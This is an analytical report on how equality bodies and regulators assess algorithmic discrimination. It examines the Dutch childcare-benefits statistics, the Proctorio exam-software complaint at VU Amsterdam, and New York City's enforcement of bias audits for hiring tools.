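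The checks on the final amount did not pass, but the Court also accepts a smaller difference if it is persistent and fairly constant over a long period. The Institute considered this difference persistent because it appeared in both years.

The Institute also considered earlier reports by other authorities and a finding by the national statistics office that about half of the recognised victims were born abroad. It concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination in all the individual complaints, which moved the burden of proof to the tax authority.

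### What the odds ratios and significance tests mean

After publication, the Dutch tax news service Nextens reported that parents of foreign origin had been eight times as likely to come under suspicion of fraud. That is about right for the risk model in 2014, which selected 2.69 per cent of parents of foreign origin and 0.33 per cent of the comparison group. But the model selected few people from either group, and when all checks are counted, parents of foreign origin were 1.94 times as likely to be checked.

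The Institute itself wrote that the authority had selected them 2.19 times more often, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of percentages. The two measures are almost equal when an outcome is rare, but the difference grows as the outcome becomes more common. The hypothetical parcel company interviewed 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, so men were 1.67 times as likely to get an interview, but the odds ratio is 2.33. If a lawyer told a court that men were 2.33 times as likely to get an interview, the company's expert would notice the mistake.

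The calculation that produced 78 and 22 per cent has the same weakness. It uses an odds ratio where it should use the ratio of percentages, which an odds ratio approximates only when outcomes are rare. The approximation was good here, since the correct ratio of 3.49 also gives 78 per cent. For all the checks in 2014, the odds ratio would have given 69 per cent instead of the correct 66.

The Institute also named the wrong value when it wrote that none of the confidence intervals (margins of uncertainty) around its odds ratios included 0. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and no odds ratio can be below 0, so excluding 0 is no evidence of a difference. Perhaps the team was thinking of the logarithm of the odds ratio, for which 0 would be correct. The intervals it published all exclude 1 as well. Equinet's English table gives the odds ratios for checks on the final amount as 1.69 and 1.19,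 but the published percentages lead to 1.72 and 1.24. The 1.19 is the ratio of the percentages, not of the odds.

These slips do not affect the conclusion, because most of the gaps are large, but they could decide a case in which the gap was 1.2. Experts in statistics read the report before publication and did not catch every slip.

The significance tests were much less informative than the odds ratios. All gave a probability below 0.001, but with so many records almost any difference would. Suppose officials check 18.0 per cent of one group and 18.3 per cent of another, with 300,000 people in each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 tries, so the difference is statistically significant, but hardly anyone would call it discrimination. Weerts warns that significance alone is never enough, and that with thousands of records a difference of a tenth of a percentage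 point can be significant. The Institute avoided relying on significance alone by judging the size of the differences separately.

### Could income explain the difference?

A more serious objection is that the Institute did not compare parents with similar incomes or allowances. The allowance rises as income falls, and Weerts notes that migration background in the Netherlands correlates with socio-economic position. A rule that selects parents with large allowances could therefore select parents of foreign origin more often, even if no official considered their origin.

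Suppose officials check 10 per cent of parents with a large allowance and 1 per cent of the others. If 600 of 1,000 parents of foreign origin have a large allowance, officials check 64 of the 1,000. If 200 of 1,000 parents of Dutch origin have one, they check 28. Parents of foreign origin are more than twice as likely to face a check, even though officials treat parents with the same size of allowance alike.

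The Institute did test whether the type of childcare, the applicant's sex or the number of children explained the gap. The gap remained each time. Among parents who used only a childminder in 2014, officials checked 19.23 per cent of those of foreign origin and 7.91 per cent of those of Dutch origin. Among parents who used both a childminder and a nursery, the figures were 34.12 and 22.88 per cent. But the team tested each explanation separately and called the result a first rough analysis. A statistician would probably have put all three factors into a single regression model, which estimates the effect of origin while holding the other factors constant. The team could have added income and the size of the allowance to the same model if it had asked for that data.

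The Institute had a good legal reason for not going further, because the cause of a difference does not matter when deciding whether to presume indirect discrimination. The accused organisation can offer other explanations afterwards, and it usually holds the data to support them. Besides, selecting people by the size of their allowance is a neutral rule that may itself be indirect discrimination. If the Institute had compared only parents with equal allowances, the effect of that rule would have disappeared from the figures, and the authority would not have had to justify it.

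So an analyst cannot choose what to hold constant on statistical grounds alone. The choice depends on which parents are in a comparable situation, and Weerts describes it as partly a value judgement. The omission matters more for direct discrimination. Comparing parents with similar incomes, allowances and family circumstances might have shown whether officials singled people out for their origin. The Institute left that issue to the individual cases.

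The authority might also have argued that parents of foreign origin made more mistakes and so deserved more checks. To test this, the Institute could have compared how often the authority checked parents of foreign origin and other parents when they had made no mistakes. But officials discover mistakes mainly by checking, so they know little about the parents they don't check. Weerts explains that a reliable estimate would ideally require checks on a random sample. Even an expert could not get such an estimate from records of parents whom the authority had selected because it already suspected them.

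### How large a difference is large enough?

The Institute's standard for a considerable difference supports the argument that these particular gaps were large, but it would make a poor general rule. According to Equinet's account, the standard is a shift of more than 25 points from an even split, so one group would have to be more than three times as likely as the other to suffer the disadvantage. At the parcel company, where 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women would get interviews, men would get 62.5 per cent of the interviews if equal numbers of men and women applied. That is a shift of only 12.5 points, but few equality lawyers would ignore such a gap.

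Its use of the Court's other test is also open to challenge. It had only two years of data, which is hardly a long period. The gap in checks on the final amount persisted, but it narrowed from 6.2 percentage points in 2014 to 3.4 in 2018, so it is hard to call it fairly constant.

According to Weerts, the four-fifths rule in American guidelines has no legal relevance in the Netherlands and is not decisive even in the United States. The rule offers a simpler test with a fixed threshold, under which the protected group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's (the impact ratio) should be at least 80 per cent. Percentages are almost never identical, and in her view practically any difference counts as unequal treatment that the organisation must justify. The size of the difference then matters at the justification stage, when the harm is weighed against the purpose. This is more demanding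 than the Institute's approach in 2022, when it first looked for a considerable or persistent difference.

An equality body that hires data scientists would still need lawyers to decide how much inequality the law allows. Several of the data professionals whom Weerts interviewed said that such choices should not be left to them. One pointed out that the same figures can give different impressions depending on how they are presented. A selection rate of 30 per cent is 5 percentage points higher than a rate of 25 per cent, or 20 per cent higher. Data scientists can warn lawyers about this effect.

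### An investigator that also judges

The Institute chose the groups, obtained the data, decided how large a difference was enough and then judged complaints on that basis. A week after publication, Verburgt (2022) argued in *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen* that the Institute should stop judging cases altogether. In his view, its procedure has too few safeguards and can easily interfere with other proceedings. He also objected that the Institute looks only at equal treatment and exposes the accused in public.

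Part of this criticism applies to any equality body that hears complaints. The concern about safeguards is stronger here, because neither the authority nor the parents saw the findings before the day of publication. The Institute had withheld the findings because they mattered so much to the individual complaints. By the time the authority could dispute the choice of groups or the meaning of "considerable", the Institute had already publicly committed itself to its findings.

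However, the figures came from the authority's own records, and its staff reviewed the program code to confirm the results were correct. They did this without seeing the Institute's interpretation, so they could find mistakes but not negotiate the conclusions. The authority could also rebut the presumption in every case, and the Institute's rulings are not binding.

The objection would be even weaker if the Institute had sent both sides a draft and published their comments with its reply. This would have added a few weeks to an inquiry that had already lasted well over a year. It might also have revealed the mistakes about odds ratios.

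The same worry exists about equality bodies that go to court. Equinet pointed out that when the European Commission proposed the Standards Directives in 2022, it wanted to stop these bodies from using evidence in court that they had obtained with their new investigative powers. In court, a judge can at least reject an equality body's statistics, whereas in the Institute's own procedure the accused organisation has to persuade the body that produced them.

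### What happened to the complaints

By November 2024 the Institute had published six judgments on these complaints. The government described them in *Vragen van het lid Heite* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024), which contains questions from a member of parliament and answers from the state secretary for finance. The Institute found indirect discrimination in all six cases and direct discrimination in none.

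In the cases that the inquiry covered, the authority could not prove, as it had to, that less drastic means would not have achieved its aim. In the sixth case, decided in September 2024, it admitted indirect discrimination in its written defence. State secretary Achahbar expected such admissions to become more common. The authority continued to contest direct discrimination and won on that point every time. The Institute accepted that the criteria used in these cases were neutral and that the parents' origin had played no part. These findings also count against the suspicion that the Institute would simply confirm whatever its own inquiry had suggested.

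Because of the statistics, no parent had to prove a pattern alone. Equinet's *Good Practice Compendium on the Use of Equality Data by Equality Bodies* (2024) reports that equality bodies elsewhere find it difficult to connect statistics with a particular person's case. The Institute avoided this difficulty by treating a general pattern as a reason to presume discrimination against each person in the group, which European case law allows.

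It later extended the presumption to complaints about years other than 2014 and 2018, and to parents with a foreign surname or a child of non-Dutch origin, according to Achahbar. The inquiry had not measured those years or looked at surnames, and some of these parents would have been in the inquiry's Dutch group. The extension is a legal inference that may well be fair, but a new analysis could have tested it.

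Progress was still slow, with almost four years between the first complaints and the sixth judgment. Each parent still needed an individual decision, for which the authority reconstructed the person's file. The Institute issues only about 150 judgments a year on all subjects and regularly misses its target times, as Rijkaart told parliament. Parents did not need a judgment to receive compensation, and most of those who complained had already received some. For them, the main benefit of a judgment may have been official recognition that they had suffered discrimination.

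### Who did the work

The Institute's own research team specified the data, linked the two datasets and ran the analysis. The Institute did not publish the team members' professions, so they may have been lawyers, social scientists or statisticians. The team also relied on the authority's analysts, who explained the systems and assembled the records, and on outside experts, who read the statistical sections.

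The calculations used the chi-square test and the odds ratio, which students learn in introductory statistics courses, and required no knowledge of machine learning. The team did not need to examine how the risk model calculated its scores. The harder tasks were finding out what the authority's records meant, combining two large datasets and choosing a comparison that matched the case law. A general data analyst who worked closely with an equality lawyer could do all of this.

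An in-house team is useful only while its members stay. An outside evaluation of the Institute from 2017 to 2022 found that its budget was sufficient but its staff turnover was high. The evaluators thought the turnover made the Institute vulnerable because it depends so heavily on knowledge. According to Rijkaart, the Institute shared this concern and has since invested in personnel management and staff development.

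It is not clear whether the Institute has hired data scientists or trained its lawyers to repeat such an analysis. It still uses outside expertise, such as the study it commissioned from Weerts. Her study can help a lawyer recognise a misleading percentage or ask for a better comparison, but it cannot replace someone who can analyse half a million records on a tax authority's laptop.

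## Exam-monitoring software in Amsterdam: weighing the other side's technical evidence

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calculated the statistics itself in the childcare benefits inquiry, and the tax authority had to answer them. When the Institute handled a complaint about exam software, it had to judge the quality of statistics supplied by the accused university.

### The complaint and the interim ruling

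Robin Pocornie was a master's student at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020/21, when the coronavirus pandemic forced most exams online. To prevent cheating, the university used Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams. Before students could see the questions, the program ran a face detection algorithm on the webcam images to check that somebody was there. Unlike face recognition, face detection finds a face without identifying the person.

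Pocornie, who is Black, said that the program often failed to find her face. It displayed messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and it sometimes shut her out during an exam, and she had to log in again. When she complained, the university replied that other students had also had trouble logging in and that skin colour had nothing to do with it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). With support from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch non-profit organisation, she went to the Institute.

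The Institute issued interim ruling 2022-146 in December 2022 and explained it in a press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022). The EU's Court of Justice allows people who cannot effectively examine a system to rely on more general data, so Pocornie could use academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. The university also agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. Together these facts were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, the first in a case about an algorithm.

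The university had offered two pieces of evidence in its defence. Proctorio had told it that an outside firm had examined the software and found no sign of discrimination, but the firm's report was secret. The university had also checked its log data, the automatic records of logins and restarts, and found nothing exceptional about Pocornie's. The Institute objected that the university had not properly compared her with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says Human Rights Institute* (2022) reported that the university had not even given their average login times. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

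### The university's report and the final ruling

The university responded with a statistical report, which one of its own professors had written, according to the *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) from the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom. The university now claimed that Pocornie had not had significantly more problems than other students taking the same exam, Times Higher Education reported in *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*.

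On 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her. It accepted that she had taken longer to get through the check at one exam and had needed to restart. But according to Times Higher Education, it attributed this to causes unrelated to her skin colour, such as her glasses or a weak internet connection. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

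### What a generalist would ask about the login data

Proctorio published some of the figures in *Response to RTL Nieuws*, a reply to a Dutch news broadcaster. Pocornie took 15 exams, getting into 14 within a minute and the other after two minutes. When a student fails the webcam test, the program automatically opens a chat with a Proctorio agent, and only the slow login had a chat transcript. The company says Pocornie blamed her glasses in that chat and passed the webcam test after adjusting or removing them.

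Her remark is fairly good evidence about the two-minute delay, because she made it at the time, before anyone was preparing a legal case. It is much weaker evidence about the other 14 exams. Someone with ordinary training in data analysis would ask several questions before accepting it, most obviously how the company counted failures.

Proctorio concludes from the missing transcripts that Pocornie passed the other checks "in two or less attempts". If the program had rejected her once at each of those 14 exams before accepting her, her record would look the same as that of a student who always passed on the first try. The conclusion also holds only if the chat always opened when it should have and the company kept every transcript. If Proctorio stored the number of rejected attempts, that would have been a better measure than the time.

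An analyst would also ask who is missing from the logs. A student who gives up before the check, or arranges to take the exam some other way, leaves no record of a failed login. If dark-skinned students did this more often than others, the logs would make the software look better than it was. The university could have looked for such students by comparing the people registered for each exam with those who logged in.

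Pocornie complained that some students "have to use a lamp in their face" to get into an exam. Proctorio says face detection depends on lighting for everyone. If she used a lamp, the program may have found her face within seconds and logged a success, even though other students had not needed special lighting. An analyst would therefore ask when she started using a lamp and give more weight to the exams she took before that.

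The explanations involving glasses and the internet connection need similar checks. If glare on her glasses caused the delay, other students with glasses should have had delays too, and an analyst could see whether lighter-skinned students with glasses were delayed as often. A poor connection could explain a restart, but it is less obvious why it would produce the message "room too dark". The university should have been able to find out from Proctorio what triggers that message.

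The most serious problem is the choice of comparator. The university compared Pocornie with everyone else who took the exam. Suppose 200 students take an exam and 20 of them have dark skin. The program at first fails to find the faces of 6 of those 20 (30 per cent) and 18 of the other 180 (10 per cent). Three quarters of the 24 students affected have lighter skin, so a dark-skinned student's difficulty looks ordinary. The university can truthfully say that many others had the same problem, even though the program is three times as likely to miss a dark-skinned student's face at first.

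To find such a difference, the university would have had to compare dark-skinned students with the rest, but it would not normally record skin colour. Even that comparison might be too broad to show a disadvantage to Pocornie, because software can work worse for Black women than for Black men. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* examined race and sex together for this reason, and concluded that a major exam-monitoring program may disadvantage students through biased algorithms.

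Finally, 15 exams is a very small sample, so a report that finds no significant difference may have had too little data to find one. Suppose that the program causes a problem in 5 per cent of most students' exams but in 15 per cent of Pocornie's. If each exam is independent, there is still about a one in three chance that she will have a problem in at most one of her 15 exams. Weerts recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

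None of these questions requires knowing how an algorithm detects a face. Good answers would also have made the university's report much more convincing. The Institute may well have asked some of them, but in its published explanation of the outcome it mentions only that the delays had other causes.

### One student or the software in general?

Bits of Freedom analysed the professor's report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center and concluded that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination. Its update does not include the reasons. Bits of Freedom was working for the complainant's side and the professor for the university, so the Institute could not safely rely on either without judging the arguments itself.

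The organisation's main complaint was the ruling's scope. According to Weerts, the interim ruling held that exam software can discriminate indirectly by race if its face detection works less well for people with darker skin. One would have expected the university to rebut this by showing that the software worked equally well for everyone. Instead, the Institute looked at what had happened to Pocornie and did not assess the software's general performance.

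There is a good argument for examining Pocornie's own exams. Weerts explains that an accuracy rate describes a group and cannot establish what happened to one member of it. Even if the software fails dark-skinned students three times as often as others, it may have failed Pocornie because of her glasses. She had complained about her own exams, and the university was entitled to answer that complaint.

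But this makes the two stages of the case oddly unequal, because general research created the presumption and data about a single student removed it. A university could use badly biased software for years and win every case in which the complainant's own record looked ordinary, as many would, given the example of the 200 students.

The result also depends on what counts as a disadvantage. If only an actual delay counts, the login data are the right evidence. Weerts takes a wider view in discussing fraud detection, writing that higher average risk scores for foreign nationals are already a legally relevant difference in treatment, even when the scores do not always trigger a check. By the same reasoning, a student would be at a disadvantage if she had to take exams with software that was less likely to work for people like her, even if it worked during her exam. Courts might not extend the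 reasoning that far. If the Institute had done so, it would have needed a test of the software, and Pocornie's login times would have mattered much less.

Equinet's handbook on equality data also advises equality bodies to treat evidence of a systemic problem as context when they decide individual cases, especially because most victims never report discrimination. The Institute had followed this approach in the childcare benefits cases.

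Others did try to test the software. According to VICE's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, a college student in the United States said that Proctorio used a face detection model that missed Black faces more than half the time. The Dutch broadcaster RTL News ran its own test a few days before the final ruling and found that the software detected Black faces worst. VPN Guide's *RTL News* (2023) quotes three Dutch academics who agreed. Proctorio objected that RTL had used a database of images, none of them from a webcam.

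Proctorio had a point, because a test on photographs measures how often the algorithm misses a face in one image, while a student cares how often the whole check fails. Suppose the algorithm misses a face in half of all images, and the check looks at ten images and fails only if the algorithm misses the face in every one. If the misses were independent, the check would fail less than once in a thousand times. But they are not independent, because the same face stays in the same bad light, so the true failure rate could be far higher. An error rate of 50 per cent on photographs is therefore compatible with a check that nearly always works and with one that often fails.

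Proctorio's objection does not show that its software is fair either, and the company refused to give RTL its own audit. The obvious solution was a test with real webcams. The university could have asked volunteers with different skin colours to log in on the same laptops in bright and dim rooms, with and without glasses, and counted the failed first attempts. To have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5 and 15 per cent, it would have needed about 140 people in each group, a manageable number for a large university with a licence for the software. The Institute could also have opened an own-initiative inquiry into whether Proctorio worked equally well for all students, without having to decide Pocornie's complaint on the result.

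### Can lawyers leave the technical work to the accused organisation?

The case is a good test of one argument against hiring technical staff, which is that the law can require an organisation to explain a system it uses when outsiders cannot see how that system works. The organisation has the data, can pay for experts and loses the case if its explanation is poor. The equality body can then deal only with the law, which its staff already know.

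This worked well up to the interim ruling. The Institute only had to read published research, notice that nobody could check a secret audit, and see that figures about one student mean little without figures about the others. A sensible lawyer could do this without testing the software or hiring anyone to inspect it. The same approach was also enough in the Facebook case, where Meta never seriously tried to rebut the presumption.

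The argument fails once the organisation submits a report that looks like proof. If nobody at the equality body can judge the report, it may accept it because a professor wrote it, and other organisations will learn that a report from any professor is enough. Or it may reject the report because the professor works for the accused, and then even an organisation with fair software could not defend itself. Both would be bad decisions, and the equality body would not know whether it was accepting a flawed report or rejecting a sound one.

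This problem would not be rare. Any dark-skinned student can rely on the general research about face detection in a complaint against any university that uses face detection. That makes the presumption of discrimination relatively easy to establish, so the university's rebuttal would decide most of these cases. The law has rightly made things easier for complainants, but as a result the equality body does its difficult technical work later in the case.

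The argument also assumes that the accused organisation understands its own system. The VU had bought the software from Proctorio, and it defended itself partly by asking Proctorio whether there was a problem. The university could analyse its own login records, but Proctorio, which could test the algorithm, was not the accused party. In reply to parliamentary questions about the case, the education minister had said that institutions must themselves make sure their software does not discriminate (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, 2022, *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)*). Erasmus Magazine reported that the Institute nevertheless did not blame the university for failing to have the software screened, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information.

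That may have been fair to the university, but it undermines the idea that an equality body can rely on the burden of proof to get the technical work done. Here it produced a report on one student's logins. If an equality body wants the accused organisation to test the software, it has to ask for a test, say what the test should measure and recognise when the answer is about something else. The Institute's request in December 2022 was broad, at least as its press release describes it. It asked the university to substantiate further that there had been no discrimination. Someone with technical knowledge would have been most useful at that point, before the university chose its own method. Drafting a more exact request would probably have taken a few days, and reading the resulting report a few more.

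### The worry that measurement neglects experience

Some critics thought the Institute had trusted technical evidence too much. In *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, an opinion piece for *de Volkskrant*, Jansen Reventlow (2023) criticised it for telling Pocornie that she had probably not experienced racism on this occasion. This problem could get worse if equality bodies hire data scientists, because staff who are good at measuring error rates may come to treat discrimination as a matter of error rates. They would then see little reason for a student to complain about a two-minute wait.

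Pocornie's complaint was not only about the two minutes. In a statement that Proctorio quotes, she said that the software "didn't recognize me as a human being" and that the university had ignored what she went through. A student who expects the software to shut her out may also spend the exam worrying, even if it never does, and the login data would still show a normal exam.

Weerts, a computer scientist, shares part of this concern. She writes that discrimination is not a technical problem, and that it also matters how people use a system and whether those it harms have an effective way to object. In its summary of her study, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), the Institute accepts that quantitative methods alone cannot demonstrate or prevent discrimination, and that testing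 for it requires people from several disciplines.

However, Pocornie's experience and good measurement mostly support the same conclusion. The login times are weak evidence because they leave out things she described, such as the lamp and the repeated attempts. An analyst who had listened to her would have known to look for them. A lawyer who believed her but could not understand the university's report would have found it harder to explain what was wrong with it.

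The student's testimony also has limits. She knew that the program had shut her out, but she could not see how it treated other students under the same lighting, so she could only suspect the reason. Besides testimony, Jansen Reventlow describes technology that fails Black people at a rate "nearly 30% higher" than white people. If it fails 10 in 100 white people, that could mean that it fails nearly 13 in 100 Black people or, if she means percentage points, nearly 40. This is a large difference for someone deciding whether a student's problems were probably due to her skin colour, and only measurement can show which figure is right.

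The Institute did not need the software's error rates to judge how VU Amsterdam had handled Pocornie's complaint. The university had waited seven months before dealing with it, and Erasmus Magazine reported that the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. In its statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university said only that it had not handled the complaint carefully enough. It apologised that Pocornie had felt unheard and promised to review its procedures.

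## New York City's hiring-software law: enforcement without technical review

New York City requires employers to publish statistics about their hiring software every year, whether or not anyone has complained. In the Amsterdam exam-software case, by contrast, the university produced its statistics because the equality body demanded them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has to check that employers publish theirs. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reported on how well the department's checks worked. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies.

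### What the law requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) restates the basic rule that an employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

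The law covers hiring and promotion tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation using machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, according to the legal definition in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). It might therefore not cover the hypothetical parcel company's deduction for career breaks if a manager simply made up the rule.

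The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department's rules treat a tool as doing this only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached. A recruiter who looks at the software's ranking, reads the applications and decides for herself could say that none of these conditions applies.

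Data & Society, a research institute, objected to this while the department was still drafting the rules. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* noted that most hiring software sorts and scores candidates before a person makes the final decision. The institute suspected that most job seekers scored by software would get no protection. It also wanted the audits to cover more than sex, race and ethnicity. Under the law, an auditor does not have to test whether software that scores video interviews gives lower marks to people with a speech impairment.

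Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and DLA Piper puts the maximum at $1,500 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe more than half a million dollars, but only if the department detected the violation.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate of each group and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6, and the men's is 1. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. Unlike the odds ratios in the Dutch childcare inquiry, impact ratios are easy to put into words, because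 a ratio of 0.6 means that women were 0.6 times as likely as men to be selected.

Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 male applicants, it must select at least 40 of 100 female applicants to reach 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb". One weakness is that the rule ignores the number of applicants, and so the possibility that a difference arose by chance.

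Local Law 144 does not use the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. An employer whose audit gives a ratio of 0.6 complies with the law by publishing it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require the employer to do anything about a disparity.

Publishing the audit ratios could still help a victim of discrimination. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a woman the tool rejected would have a figure that complainants in Europe usually lack. The Dutch Institute, for example, spent about ten months getting comparable data from the tax authority. But a lawyer using a published ratio has to know what the auditor counted and left out.

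### How a good ratio can hide a bad tool

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the percentage of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi et al., 2023) argues that this method cannot reliably detect bias, and shows it failing on data from a real recruitment application. For example, if software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio (one group's percentage divided by the other's) is 1. Yet no woman gets an interview if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 candidates.

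Combining different jobs can have a similar effect. In this invented example, a tool disadvantages women who apply to be engineers and men who apply to be receptionists, but the combined figures show no disparity between women and men.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Receptionist | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
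| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1 |

The rules generally require audits to use data from the tool's actual use, but in some circumstances an employer can rely on an audit of other employers' data. A hospital could then publish ratios that mostly describe how the software treated warehouse workers rather than the hospital's own applicants.

Missing data are a further problem, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the final rules require the auditor to report how many people the ratios leave out for this reason. Suppose that a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 40 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the tool selected 220 of 600 women, and their ratio falls to 0.73. If all 200 were men, the tool selected 240 of 600 men, who then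 have the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.89. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the published 0.9 which sex the tool selects at a lower rate. Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools in their study could often breach the four-fifths rule once they considered applicants with missing data.

When calculating impact ratios, an auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. If 5,000 people apply, the auditor could exclude a group of 90. If the tool selects half of the other applicants but only 18 of those 90, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, but the auditor still does not have to calculate a ratio for the group.

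A lawyer could learn to watch for all of this in a day or two without knowing how the software works. To a lawyer who lacks that training, though, a ratio of 1 looks like proof that a tool is fair.

### What researchers found in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. As far as they knew, the department kept no public register, and part of the team published its own list in late 2023. Some employers put the reports in obscure places on their websites, and some replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy.

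They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. This gap overstates non-compliance, because not all such software scores candidates, and not every company whose software does is breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the law's definition, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues, whose study Gerchick and colleagues summarise, call this situation "null compliance".

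The results that employers published were mostly good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent were above 0.8. A fifth had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. These ratios are weak evidence that hiring software in New York is nearly always fair, because employers can avoid publishing by deciding that the law does not cover their tools, and an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has more reason to do so than one with a ratio of 0.95.

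Auditors also told Groves and colleagues in interviews that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law was open enough to interpretation that bad actors could pick favourable figures. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), observe that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits can therefore both satisfy the law but differ greatly in quality, and an official who only checks that an audit exists will treat them the same.

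### The Comptroller's audit

The Comptroller's office examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was ineffective. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the method. Both work for a consultancy that advises employers on the audits the law requires, so they have some interest in making the law look important. They report that the state auditors interviewed staff at the department, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and its Commission on Human Rights. The auditors also read the department's procedures, tested its complaints system, and repeated the department's review of the 32 companies.

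The department relied mainly on complaints, but it received extremely few and had not tried to find out why. Its website did not explain how to complain about a hiring tool. The state auditors called the city's general information line, 311, posing as people who wanted to complain, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

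Even a perfect telephone line would probably not have produced many complaints. An applicant who receives a rejection email usually doesn't know that software scored her, and an employer that ignored the law won't have told her. The law lets the department look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but the department rarely did so. It did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year, or follow up cases at federal agencies that involved hiring software.

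Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, had already found 32 companies that published bias audits. The department reviewed these companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results.

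DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller blamed the department's failure to follow its own procedures. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for deciding whether an employer had broken the law but did not use it. It also did not consult the Office of Technology and Innovation about potential violations, although it could have.

### Did the department need expertise or diligence?

The Comptroller's staff worked from the same published audits as the department, so a lack of access does not explain the difference. It is harder to tell whether the department lacked technical knowledge, because Timko and Schmidt do not say how many of the 17 potential violations were of each type, and the types call for very different skills.

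Anyone with a web browser can check whether an employer has posted a summary and whether the audit is more than a year old. Checking an auditor's independence is ordinary investigative work, in which an investigator would ask who paid the auditor and whether it had helped to develop the tool. Statistical training becomes useful for questions about data and methods, such as why an employer used another company's data or how many applicants the ratios leave out.

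The calculations that the law requires need little expertise. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm built to do them. They still found problems with the reliability of data and with the ratios themselves, and somebody has to judge those problems.

The unused workbook suggests that a lack of diligence was a large part of the problem. Following a set procedure does not require a computer scientist, and an office that ignores its own workbook might also ignore a statistician it employed. The department also said it had limited resources, which may be why nobody spent much time on the 32 companies.

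The failure to consult the technology office is better evidence for having technical staff in the department. The city already employed people who could have helped, but someone who thinks a ratio of 0.95 settles the matter has no reason to ask them. One employee with a basic knowledge of statistics might have been enough to see that there was a question, even if the technology office had then done most of the work.

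The contrast between 17 and 1 also needs some caution because the 17 were only potential violations. The department declined to investigate them all fully, so some may be lawful. One company can commit several violations, so the number does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

The result does not apply directly to equality bodies, because the department has an easier task. Under Local Law 144, it checks only whether employers have tested their tools and published the results. An equality body has to decide whether a ratio of 0.6 amounts to discrimination and whether the employer can justify it. The department's failure is a reason to worry about any office that receives technical reports without a plan for reading them, but it does not show how much expertise an equality body needs for its harder task.

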